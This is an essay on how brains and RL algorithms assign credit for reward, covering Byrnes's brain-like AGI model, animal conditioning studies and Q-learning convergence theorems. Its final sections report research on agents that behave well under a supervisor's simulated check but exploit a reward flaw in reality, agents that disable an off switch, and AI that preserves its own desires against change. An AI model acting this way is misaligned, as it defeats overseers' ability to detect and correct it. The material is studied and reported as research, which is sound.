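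Sometimes the brain should skip the update. Suppose someone is working on an equation when an alarm reminds them of an appointment. How they feel about the appointment is no evidence of whether their last step in the algebra was good. Byrnes proposes that the learning rate briefly falls to zero at such moments, which would also let people leave a plan and return to it later without losing interest.

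An eligibility trace changes which neurons count as active. Neurons in the brain's taste area can stay chemically marked for hours after they fire, so when nausea comes, the brain assigns the blame to the marked neurons instead of the current thought.

Byrnes calls the next qualification "Finders Keepers". Once one concept predicts the valence well, later concepts gain no credit unless they predict it better, which resembles blocking. In the café example, a friend who starts coming along after the guess has reached 1 gets no credit for the cake. If Byrnes is right, the order in which someone meets things affects what they come to want, even if each thing predicts the reward equally well.

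A person can't decide what gets credit but can influence it by choosing what to think about. Crying works in a similar way. Byrnes once started crying when his boss shouted at him, although he badly wanted not to, but he can bring on tears by picturing kittens shivering in the rain. He thinks someone who hates an activity could similarly learn to like it by thinking the right thoughts at the right time, though not easily. An AGI might find it easier, since it might be able to edit its predictors directly.

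### From a liking to a plan

The bite makes the cake seem good, and Byrnes uses a ladder of thoughts to explain why someone would then phone a bakery to get one. The ladder runs from idly thinking about cake, through a possible plan and a decision, to the fork approaching the mouth. Since childhood, his predictors have learned that each of these thoughts tends to come before the next, and that the last ones tend to come just before the real thing. So as soon as the cake itself seems good, all these thoughts do too, and the later ones seem best. Each step towards the cake raises the valence, so each new thought tends to displace the one before it.

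This also avoids a problem with TD learning, which without a trace moves credit back only one state per trial, as in the chain of three states. At 0.3 seconds per step, credit for a holiday would need nearly ten million holidays to reach the planning stage a month earlier. But the concept "my holiday" is active both when someone books the flights and when they lie on the beach, so when the concept gains credit on the beach, booking the flights immediately gains credit too.

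Eli Tyre, a reader of the series, asked whether valence depends on how strongly a thought activates the concept or on how likely the thought is to lead to cake. Vividly imagining a mouthful activates the concept far more than looking for a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk, but the search is more likely to lead to cake. If only activation counted, people would daydream about cake and never shop for ingredients. Tyre noted that people do both, so the answer might be some mixture.

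Byrnes replied that some signals in the cortex must distinguish a workable plan from a fantasy, because people can tell the two apart. The predictors learn very early in life to use these signals to help predict good outcomes. Fantasies still have some positive valence, partly because they sometimes turn into plans and partly because imagining something can itself trigger a reward. After the exchange, he rewrote this part of the series to avoid committing to a particular account of what makes a thought more "real".

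His reply implies that valence tracks likelihood only to the extent that the predictors have learned which signals indicate it. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any balance between daydreaming and planning would fit it until somebody identifies those signals.

### Why reading about cocaine isn't addictive

Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him more or less unmoved. His explanation is that this knowledge is in his world-model, while a desire for the drug would have to come from his Thought Assessors. Taking cocaine would send them a strong correction signal, but hearing about it doesn't, which is why people become addicted by using cocaine and not by reading about how it affects dopamine.

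A learner of this kind therefore judges plans by what its predictors have already learned, not by how much reward it expects. It can know that the two differ and still follow its predictors, so it won't automatically become a reward optimizer. To want reward itself, it needs a concept of reward, or of feeling good, and that concept has to gain credit. Byrnes thinks this has happened to nearly everyone to a limited extent, since people want to feel good but also care about other things.

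Knowledge can still motivate if it involves something that already has a valence. In the comments on Lawrence Chan's summary of shard theory, Byrnes says he has deliberately avoided cocaine all his life because he knows it would addict him and he doesn't want to be an addict. Similarly, someone who loves new experiences, or admires friends who take the drug, may be drawn to it by description alone. This must happen fairly often, since nobody has felt the drug's effects before their first dose.

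The rats that suddenly sought out salt when their bodies seemed to be short of it are harder to explain. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, another of Byrnes's essays, compares that result with a seemingly contradictory one, in which animals apparently do need to experience a thing before they want it. His explanation of the salt result is that the rats had already learned to expect a salty taste. When that prediction reached hardwired circuits that registered a shortage of salt, the circuits overrode the predictor's negative estimate of valence. So an animal can want something it has never found rewarding, provided one of its predictors already links that thing to something the hardwired circuits respond to. Someone who has never taken cocaine has no predictor that has learned such a link from experience.

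### The rule is already gradient descent

Byrnes says that "whatever is active gets the credit" is what a gradient-descent update, or something very similar, would do by default. In the café example, the predictor's guess is the sum of weight × activity over the concepts. If its error is ½ × (actual valence − guessed valence)², then by the chain rule the gradient for each weight is −(actual valence − guessed valence) × the concept's activity. Moving against this gradient gives the update in the example.

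In the small network with the mat and the paper bag, backpropagation also credited both at the output. It differed from the three-factor rule only in the layer below. In Byrnes's picture, the predictor's error doesn't reach that layer, just as reward wouldn't reach it if an engineer trained only the last layer.

So local plasticity can't be the main difference between the brain as Byrnes describes it and an artificial network. His learner differs from a policy trained end to end in its architecture, which stores beliefs separately from desires and uses a critic during planning. If the bakery moves across town, Byrnes updates his belief about where it is and goes to the new address because he still likes the cake. A simple policy that doesn't plan would have to learn to go there by being rewarded for it.

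In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI would be hard to make safe. He thinks it would be more like MuZero than a language model, though not exactly like either. MuZero is DeepMind's game-playing program, which learns a model of its game and uses learned value estimates to search for good moves. DeepMind trained it with backpropagation, so this kind of architecture doesn't require the brain's learning rule.

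Byrnes illustrates the separation of beliefs from desires with the example of Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts who watches Ahmed learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. Pretraining a language model is different, because learning to predict a word in a given context also makes the model produce it there. Byrnes guesses that this kind of imitation explains about 99 per cent of a current language model's competent behaviour, and later training the rest, but he allows that reinforcement learning may come to matter more. Either way, a language model acquires human-like dispositions before it receives any reward, while his brain-like learner would have to build its desires from reward alone.

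The separation is incomplete even in his own account. Valence also trains the cortex to produce thoughts that will score well, so reward affects which plans come to mind as well as how the predictors judge them. The cortex works more like a policy, and the active-thought rule for predictors doesn't fully describe how it learns.

### How the predictions differ from shard theory's

Byrnes agrees with Pope and Turner that the baby comes to want juice rather than the firing of her reward circuit. They differ more over which thoughts get credit. Shard theory emphasises the thoughts that led to the reward, whereas Byrnes's rule credits whatever is active when the reward arrives, whether or not it helped bring the reward about.

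Suppose a parent puts cake in the mouth of a child who is sitting still. On Byrnes's account, the concept of cake gains valence, and a child old enough to plan may go looking for cake even though nothing she did has ever got her any. If reward strengthened only the decisions that came before it, she would have little reason to look. Pope and Turner can explain part of this, since they accept that things that predict reward become rewarding. The prediction therefore counts more against a simple version of shard theory than against theirs.

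Shard theory and Byrnes also describe conflicts between wants differently. In shard theory, several shards can bid for plans at once. For Byrnes, options also compete one after another, because a single thought takes up much of the cortex. For example, someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and keeps whichever thought has the higher valence. He adds that the same option can feel better or worse depending on which aspect of it a person has in mind. The dieter who hides the Oreos would fit either description.

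Bodily states matter more in Byrnes's account. If he feels sick when he phones the bakery, a predictor signals that the call will lead to eating, and the hardwired circuits lower the call's valence at once, without any new learning. The order feels unpleasant even though he knows he will be well by the time the cake arrives. A shard could also depend on how sick someone feels, but reinforcement alone could build that dependence only from earlier experience of nausea.

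Chan also wrote in the summary that Byrnes treats complex drives such as disgust as hardwired, whereas in shard theory people learn them. Byrnes called this contrast confused. He more or less agrees that genes can hardcode only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions. He thinks the disgust reaction is innate, the concept of disgust is part of the learned world-model, and a trained predictor links the two, like an extra output attached to a larger network. He has no firm view on how people come to defer to authority.

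Byrnes gives the learning rule less weight in explaining personality than his account of credit might suggest. He strongly agrees with a reader's proposal that much of the variation in human personality comes from how strongly each person's hardwired circuits weight different drives. If so, like Pope's two children with the same juice, people could come to want different things even if they assign credit identically.

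### Established neuroscience and conjecture

Parts of this picture are uncontroversial. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for functions such as hunger and pain, taste signals reach both the brainstem and the cortex, and people salivate before they eat. There is also direct evidence that animals consider options one after another. Byrnes cites a 2007 study by Johnson and Redish in which, when rats were at a fork in a maze, activity in their hippocampus represented first one route and then the other.

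Byrnes conjectures that the brain has dozens to hundreds of Thought Assessors, each with its own teaching signal. In support, he cites Lischinsky and colleagues (2023), who found that two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins respond in very different circumstances and connect to different targets. This is what he would expect, but the finding covers only two groups, and he admits that he has no very solid evidence either way. He hasn't simulated his basic circuit, and in 2024 he removed much of an earlier discussion of brain anatomy because he decided it was wrong.

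Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific training signals, so the praise comes from someone already inclined towards the idea and adds no new evidence.

The account is most speculative about the values people usually care about most. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, even compassion and a sense of justice come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. Byrnes says nobody yet knows which circuits would produce them. He also says reward can depend on thoughts, as when someone lying alone in bed remembers a joke and laughs. Such rewards could explain a vegan's principles, but an observer can't see them, which is also the weakness of Pope's explanation.

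The active-thought rule also depends on disputed claims about dopamine. If Jeong and colleagues are right that a reward makes an animal search back through its memory for causes, credit could go to something that was no longer in mind when the reward came. Byrnes could reply that remembering a cause makes it active again. To test the rule directly, an experimenter would have to give people the same reward, vary only what they were thinking about when it arrived, and then see what they chose.

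## Do animals and people given the same reward come to want different things?

Two rats can get the same food after the same signal and come to want different things. One learns to run to the tray where the food arrives, and the other to the signal. On Byrnes's account, the difference would depend on what each rat was thinking about when the food came. But the rats could also differ in how they assign credit, or in wiring they had before training.

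Two tests help show whether a rat has acquired a value or a habit. In a devaluation test, the experimenter makes the food unappealing by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. The experimenter then presents the signal without food, so the rat can't learn anything new about what follows it. A rat that approached the signal only to get food should lose interest. In extinction, the experimenter keeps presenting the signal without food and measures how long the response lasts. A rat that persists in either test may want the signal for its own sake, or may be repeating an old movement. Habit is a less likely explanation if the rat will learn a new action to get the signal.

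### A cue that comes second

In blocking, what an animal already knows stops a new cue from gaining credit. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained hungry rats to press a bar for food and then used a noise, a light or both to warn of a brief shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the presses during the warning by the total during the warning and an equal period just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the warning had no effect, and 0 means the rats stopped pressing.

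| Training, always followed by shock | Median ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials with noise and light | 0.05 |
| 16 trials with noise, then 8 with noise and light | 0.45 |
| 24 trials with noise | 0.44 |

The rats in the first two rows had the same eight pairings of light and shock, but only those in the first row came to fear the light. The others reacted to it much like rats that had never experienced it with a shock. Giving them many more trials with both cues made no difference. They also didn't start to fear the light if Kamin afterwards taught them that the noise was safe, which suggests that they hadn't learned about the light and weren't just responding to the stronger cue.

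When Kamin first added the light to the noise, 106 of 153 rats pressed relatively more than on the trial before, and only 17 pressed less. This counts against his first suspicion, that the rats were too occupied with the noise to notice the light. The rats could also use the light when it provided new information. A single trial in which no shock followed the two cues together raised the ratio to 0.31, compared with 0.02 in rats that had heard the noise alone without a shock. The rats may still have stopped attending to the light once it proved uninformative, a possibility Kamin left open.

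The two groups of rats had different histories, but this mattered only because of how the rats assigned credit. If they had credited every cue present, both groups would have come to fear the light. Kamin used shock instead of reward, though he mentions that a colleague had found much the same in pigeons working for food.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 experiments with mice and rats, some using shock and others food, and none produced significant blocking. For the last, they registered their plan in advance and copied a published food experiment with 60 rats. Together, the results were nearly eight times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was. In three experiments, including the last, the animals that should have learned about the added cue hardly responded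 to it, so animals showing blocking could hardly have responded less. Without those three, the results still favoured no blocking by about six to one.

Fabian Soto replied that ten of the experiments used two cues from the same sense, which animals may treat as a single event. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, objected, among other things, that the experiments used only one kind of control group. Maes, Krypotos and colleagues answered Soto in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, pointing out that many other experiments have found blocking with cues from the same sense. They accept that blocking is real but think it is harder to obtain than the literature suggests. So Byrnes's "Finders Keepers" may hold only under conditions that nobody has yet identified.

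### Tastes and illness

Blocking depends on what an animal has learned, but some cues have an advantage from the start. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise with each lick. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others a shock. When they later tested the flavour separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

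The shocked rats had clearly noticed the light and noise, and the sick rats the flavour. Attention while drinking can't easily explain the result either, because on the first occasion the rats couldn't have known whether shock or illness was coming. The most likely explanation is Byrnes's, that the brain's wiring favours tastes as predictors of illness. But adult rats have eaten many meals, so this experiment alone can't rule out that they had learned from experience that food can cause illness.

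Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes hours later. An eligibility trace like those in the striatum would fade too soon to link the two. A mark that halved every second would fall to about a thousandth of its strength in ten seconds, whereas one that halved every two hours would still be at 71 per cent after one hour. The hours-long mark that Byrnes describes in the brain's taste area would last long enough.

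A trace that long would cause trouble if every sense had one, because a rat sees and hears thousands of things in an hour, and all of them would share the blame. The long trace works for food because the wiring already limits the candidates to the few foods the rat has eaten in that time.

Garcia and Koelling showed that perfect correlation with an outcome isn't enough for a feature to gain credit. They kept the cues the same and varied the outcome, so they didn't show that one reward can produce different wants.

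### The lever or the food tray

In the experiments where rats run to different places, a lever slides into the cage for several seconds, and then food arrives in a tray. The rats don't have to do anything to get the food. Those that approach and handle the lever are called sign-trackers, and those that go to the tray while the lever is out are called goal-trackers.

Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, used two lines of rats bred for 20 generations to move about either a lot or a little in an unfamiliar place. The more active line reliably became sign-trackers and the less active line goal-trackers. Both lines learned at the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both.

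The sign-trackers valued the lever more. When the rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without food, both lines did so more often than rats for which lever and food had been unrelated, but the effect was larger in the sign-trackers.

Their dopamine responses differed too. In five sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew over six days of training while the response to the food shrank, much as TD learning predicts. In five goal-trackers, the response to the food stayed high although they had learned that the lever predicted it. Flagel and colleagues then gave other rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during seven training sessions. The drug suppressed both behaviours while it was active. In an eighth session without the drug, the sign-trackers still ignored the lever, but the goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as if they had never received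 it.

This looks like two forms of credit assignment, only one of which needs dopamine. Later work supports a weaker version of that claim. According to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, briefly silencing dopamine neurons while the cue is present also disrupts learning of sign-tracking but not goal-tracking. However, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) found that rats need D1 dopamine receptors to learn either behaviour, but need D2 receptors only to learn sign-tracking.

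It is also uncertain what dopamine causes animals to learn. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The rats learned which events followed the cues, which is closer to what a goal-tracker learns, but the cues gained no value of their own. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine's special role is to make cues attractive.

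#### Why do the rats differ?

Breeding rats for activity reliably produces sign-trackers, so inherited wiring must matter. The two lines might not get the same reward from the same pellet, since food released more dopamine in the active line before training began. That difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because Flagel and colleagues found the same two patterns in ordinary rats, six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers, whose initial dopamine responses to food were similar.

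All the rats may have both forms of learning but differ in how much they rely on each. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014) reproduced the effects of the dopamine blocker on both groups with a computer model that combines two learning systems. There is also some evidence that the two forms use separate circuits. In *Chemogenetic Inhibition of Lateral Hypothalamus Inputs to the Paraventricular Thalamus Reduces Goal-Tracking* (2026), suppressing a pathway from the hypothalamus to the thalamus made rats visit the tray less while the lever was out, but didn't affect how they treated the lever.

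The type of cue also matters. The study of dopamine receptors used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a clicking sound to produce goal-tracking, because a rat can approach and handle a lever but not a click. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (2012) adds that sign-tracking depends on the animal's bodily needs. A rat's learning rule alone therefore doesn't determine whether it comes to want a cue, even one that predicts food perfectly.

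#### Does a sign-tracker value the lever?

The rats in the nose-poking test made a new movement to get the lever, which suggests that they wanted it. Researchers use devaluation tests to find out whether rats want the lever independently of the food. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with a lever and drops of sugar water. Half of them then drank sugar water in their home cages just before an injection that made them ill, and the other half had the drink and the illness on different days. A single pairing made many rats refuse sugar water completely two days later.

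When the lever next appeared, the rats that had been ill after drinking went to the tray less, but their interest in the lever didn't fall. Morrison and colleagues concluded that sign-tracking doesn't depend on an idea of the food that follows. But few of their rats were strong sign-trackers. The researchers divided the rats at the midpoint of a range of behaviour that leaned towards going to the tray, so some of their "sign-trackers" would have counted as goal-trackers in other studies.

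The result also depends on how the experimenter devalues the food. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, let rats fill up on either the pellets that followed the lever or ordinary chow. After five training sessions, sign-trackers approached the lever equally often whichever food they had eaten. After 17 sessions, they approached it less when they were full of the pellets. If long training only turned the approach into a habit, they should have become less sensitive to the pellets' value. But in other sign-trackers with equally long training, pairing the pellets with illness did not change how much they approached the lever. Goal-trackers responded less when full of the pellets after both short and long training.

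A rat full of pellets feels the change in its body during the test, but a rat that was ill after eating pellets has to work out, in a different place and at least a day later, that the lever now leads to something it dislikes. Rats pressing a lever to earn pellets can show the same difference. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), they pressed less when full but kept pressing after illness had put them off the pellets. Sign-trackers might therefore persist because they don't use what they know about the food, rather than because they have grown attached to the lever.

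*Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (2015) supports this explanation. The researchers taught rats that a light meant food in the tray, then paired the food with illness, and later trained the rats with a lever. Even before the lever training, the rats that would become sign-trackers kept going to the tray when the light came on, although they had learned to dislike the food as much as the others had.

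The evidence from extinction is similar. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* cites evidence that sign-tracking fades more slowly than goal-tracking once the food stops. But a habit could also fade slowly. Some studies also find sign-tracking less persistent. Keefer and colleagues list two in which devaluation reduced it. A better test of whether the lever has become a value would be to put rats off the food and then see whether they learn a new action to get the lever.

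### Monkeys that credit the wrong choice

None of these experiments deliberately altered how an animal assigns credit. Brain damage can come closer. In *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain* (2010), Walton, Behrens and colleagues removed part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, from three monkeys and compared them with three others. In each session, a monkey chose repeatedly among three new pictures, each with its own chance of giving a reward. Halfway through the 300 trials, a different picture became the most likely to give a reward.

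At first, the monkeys with brain damage found the best picture about as quickly as the others, but they failed to settle on the new best picture after the change. Across the tasks, they switched pictures between 1.6 and 4.7 times as often as before surgery, so they weren't stuck on the old one.

The damaged monkeys still learned from reward, but they spread the credit over whatever they had chosen at around that time. Suppose a monkey had chosen picture A many times, then tried B and got a reward. A healthy monkey became more likely to choose B again, whereas a damaged one became more likely to go back to A. If a damaged monkey had been rewarded for choosing A just before it tried B, B got some of the credit for that earlier reward. Picture C, which the monkey hadn't chosen lately, got none.

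Healthy monkeys also did this to a small extent. The damage removed the more precise learning that normally outweighs this tendency, without increasing the tendency itself. People seem to have both kinds of learning. *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* (2016) found precise and imprecise learning running in parallel in human volunteers, and linked the precise kind to activity in the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

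This is the most direct evidence in animals that changing how credit is assigned changes what a learner chooses when the rewards on offer are the same. But the damage may not have altered the learning rule itself, because a monkey that can't remember its latest choice until the reward arrives would make similar mistakes under any rule. The location of the critical region is also uncertain. Walton and colleagues aimed to damage areas 11 and 13, but according to *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, a 2022 review, later work places the region further to the side, in area 47/12o.

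The errors do not always last, either. In three further tasks, the odds of reward never changed. When rewards were fairly common, the damaged monkeys learned as quickly as the others. In the task with the scarcest rewards, they did worse over the first 75 trials, but the groups did not differ significantly over the next 75. With only three animals in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result fits the view that precise and imprecise credit lead to the same choices if the situation is stable and training lasts long enough.

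These preferences were hardly lasting values, because the pictures were new in every session and a monkey presumably chose one only for the reward it might bring. Walton and colleagues didn't devalue the reward, but they cite earlier work in which animals with orbitofrontal damage had trouble changing their response to a cue after its particular reward had lost its appeal.

### Partners and slot machines

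Healthy people also vary in how precisely they assign credit. Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall (2023), in *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment*, scanned 28 people while they played an investment game. On each turn, players could invest up to $10 with one of four partners, whose faces they saw. In another version, they invested in one of four coloured slot machines. The investment quadrupled, and the partner or machine returned up to half of the total. Some partners returned more than others, and the four machines had the same rates of return as the four partners.

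People nevertheless treated them differently. They invested an average of $7.12 with the most generous partner and $6.43 with the equally generous machine. With the least generous, the averages were $1.71 for the partner and $2.71 for the machine.

Lamba and colleagues explained this with a model in which some of each prediction error goes to the partner or machine that caused it and the rest is divided equally among the other three. The share that went to the cause averaged 74 per cent for partners and 54 per cent for machines. So when a partner paid out more than expected, each of the other three partners got about 9 per cent of the credit, compared with about 15 per cent for each of the other machines when a machine did. Credit was also assigned more precisely after gains than after losses.

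People who assigned credit more precisely had more distinct and consistent patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex for each partner or machine. Differences in learning rate didn't account for this, and the brain's response to prediction errors was equally strong in both versions of the game. The same person assigned credit more precisely in one version than in the other, which suggests that precision depended more on how clearly people represented the possible causes, and perhaps on attention, than on a fixed rule or fixed wiring.

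The evidence is correlational, because nobody altered the patterns in the prefrontal cortex to see whether credit changed. Faces may also be easier to tell apart than coloured machines, although Lamba and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which people still learned faster about partners when the images were equally complex. And the game measured what people expected to earn. Someone could invest heavily with a generous partner because they expect a good return, without caring about that partner once the game is over.

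Reward is also harder to hold fixed in people than in rats. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, review evidence that a person's current goal helps determine what the brain treats as a reward. People can learn from an outcome that meant nothing to them a moment earlier if it serves a goal they have just adopted. If some of Lamba's players wanted to find out whom to trust and others only wanted the money, the same payment may have been a different reward for each group.

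## With enough training, does only the reward signal matter?

When Walton and colleagues kept the odds of reward fixed, the monkeys that assigned credit imprecisely mostly came to choose as well as the others. If more experience always had this effect, the way a learner assigns credit would affect only how fast it learns. Mathematicians have proved something close to this for simple artificial learners. Their theorems are the best argument that only the reward matters, but they rest on conditions that people, animals and large networks often don't meet.

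### What the theorems prove

The simplest theorem concerns value iteration, a method for a learner that already knows every reward and where every action leads. The learner keeps a table with a value estimate for each state and repeatedly replaces every entry:

new V(s) = the highest, over all actions, of (r + γV(s′))

Suppose two learners start with tables whose corresponding entries differ by at most 100. In each sweep, both learners add the same rewards to γ times their current estimates. If γ is 0.9, the entries differ by at most 90 after the first sweep and by less than 1 after 44 sweeps. The difference keeps shrinking towards zero, so both learners converge on the same table, whatever numbers they started with.

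Animals and most programs don't start with a complete map of consequences. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, works without one. It keeps an estimate, Q, for each action in each state, and after every step it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × the highest Q in s′)

Here α is the learning rate. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge on the correct ones with probability 1 if several conditions hold. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates must shrink, but not too fast. The world must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, so that what follows an action depends only on the action and the current state. Rewards must stay within some limit. The learner must also store its estimates in a look-up table,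 with a separate entry for each action in each state.

The condition on learning rates matters because a starting estimate can otherwise survive endless training. With rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the influence of the starting estimate fades to zero. With rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the share that survives is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches one half, so the starting estimate keeps at least half of its influence however much experience the learner gets.

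### From the same policy to the same values

These theorems are about value estimates and the policies that follow from them. Someone who concludes that only reward determines values must also argue that learners with the same policy care about the same things.

If every condition holds, the converged table determines what the learner does in every state, including states where things that usually occur together appear separately. The learner will have tried pizza without reward and reward without pizza many times each, and it will choose the reward, which makes it a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. Two such learners can behave differently only where two actions are exactly equally good. Watkins and Dayan note that there may be several optimal policies for this reason, even though the correct estimates are unique.

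So nearly everything depends on whether the separating situations come up in training, as the tone without the light did not.

### Trying everything

Turner illustrates the problem with a person who has never taken cocaine, which would be extremely rewarding but is on the other side of the world. Value iteration would pass the drug's high value back, state by state, until the person set off to get some. Real people don't have to learn to do this, because they don't try everything. An agent that did would soon try something fatal, so Turner thinks the theorems don't apply to capable agents in the real world.

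Many artificial agents choose partly at random, so every action keeps some probability above zero, but that probability can be tiny. If a softmax policy scores one of two actions 10 points below the other, it tries that action about once in 22,000 choices. If the gap is 20 points, it does so about once in 485 million. Such an agent satisfies the theorems' first condition only if it keeps making choices forever.

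An agent that can foresee how an experience would change it may also avoid that experience on purpose. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He avoids both cigarettes and cocaine for this reason, so he has never received the reward that would have changed his desires. He expects capable AI systems to protect their desires in this way by default, because an agent that wants something in the distant future is more likely to get it if it keeps wanting it. For example, someone campaigning to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made them perfectly content with the world as it is. Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, though, since people often welcome the ways their desires change as they get older.

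Turner imagines an agent that has so far been rewarded for eating raspberries, and now learns that a maze contains a blueberry worth 100 times as much reward. He thinks the agent might stay out of the maze, because it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries instead. Critics doubt this. One replied that an agent able to predict the blueberry's effect on its learning could also predict the reward, and would go and get the blueberry. The critic's example was EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its game and plans with it.

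Both could be right about different agents. EfficientZero's plans include predicted rewards, so the blueberry counts in favour of entering the maze even before the agent has eaten one. Byrnes's human planner judges plans with predictors that have learned only from experience, so they don't yet favour blueberries. The same foresight could lead one agent into the maze and keep the other out, so whether an agent explores enough for the theorem to apply can depend on how it learns and plans.

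### Networks and a changing world

Few interesting learners keep a separate entry for every situation, and Watkins showed that Q-learning may not converge correctly when estimates are stored in other ways. Suppose a dog can't tell two paper bags apart, so it has a single estimate for both. One bag always leads to a reward of 1 and the other leads to none. If the dog meets the first bag seven times in ten, its estimate settles around 0.7. Another dog that meets that bag three times in ten settles around 0.3. Given a choice between a bag and a guaranteed reward of 0.5, the first dog takes the bag and the second takes the guaranteed reward, however long they have trained.

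In a large network, by contrast, many settings of the weights usually fit the training equally well, as in Gunasekar and colleagues' simpler learners. Narrowing them down requires new situations in which those settings would produce different behaviour, rather than more repetition of the same ones.

The rules of the world also change, especially for a child who is growing up. This violates another of the theorem's conditions, but it may help the case that early accidents don't matter. A learner in a changing world does better if its learning rate stops shrinking. With a constant rate of 0.1, random rewards keep the learner's estimates from ever settling exactly, but only about 0.003 per cent of the initial estimate remains after 100 updates.

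### When the limit depends on the algorithm

Even learners that explore forever can end up behaving differently when given the same rewards. In a well-known example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent on a grid has to get from one side of a cliff to the other. Each step earns a reward of −1, and falling earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Ten per cent of the time, the agent moves in a random direction. Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge, while a closely related algorithm called Sarsa learns a longer route away from the edge.

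The two algorithms credit a move for different consequences. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, as if the best move will always follow. Sarsa uses the estimate for the move the agent actually makes next, even if that move is random. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh and colleagues (2000) call methods like Q-learning off-policy, because they can learn from hypothetical actions. On each of the ten squares beside the cliff, the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of randomly stepping over the edge, so its chance of falling on each crossing is about 22 per cent. Sarsa's estimates include this risk, so it learns to take a slightly longer route away from the cliff.

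If the random moves gradually stop, the danger disappears and Sarsa learns to walk along the edge too. So cliff walking alone doesn't refute the convergence argument.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove that other differences can be permanent. They consider what happens when something overrides an agent's choice, such as a supervisor, a safety constraint, a damaged motor or random exploration. The objectives behind several common algorithms have the same optimal policies when nothing overrides the agent's choices, but different ones when something does.

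Q-learning converges on the policy that would be best if nothing ever overrode its actions. A version of Sarsa called virtual Sarsa does the same, because it updates using an action drawn from its own policy rather than the action carried out. Empirical Sarsa uses the action carried out. If it converges, its policy accounts for future overriding but not for overriding of the current action. Evolution strategies use only the total reward each policy earns, so they favour the policy that earns most with the overriding in place.

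In one of their experiments, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but gets the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. In simulation, completing the task earns 1 less than exploiting a flaw in the reward, with rewards of 0 and 1. In reality, completing the task earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before a real attempt, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, and the average rewards can be calculated from the rules.

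| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average a reward of 1.8. An agent trained with evolution strategies gets more by behaving well in the supervisor's simulation and exploiting the flaw afterwards. The Q-learning agent never learns to hide what it is doing, so the supervisor keeps catching it. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning may therefore be preferable, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

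They found a similar split in two other tests, with each pair of algorithms failing one. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which didn't take account of interference with their actions, left an off switch alone but drank whisky that gave a small reward and then made many of their moves random. The other two algorithms did take account of interference, so they avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

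Overriding an agent breaks the convergence theorem's assumptions, because what happens can then depend on the agent's whole policy and not just on its action. Defenders of the convergence argument can fairly raise this objection, but anyone who supervises an agent creates the same conditions. Despite having the same rewards and environment, the agents ended up with opposite dispositions towards an off switch. The environments were tiny, and an agent that disables a switch to reach its goal need not care about the switch for its own sake. Still, the results show that different algorithms don't always approach the same limit as training continues.

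### Does training select for reward anyway?

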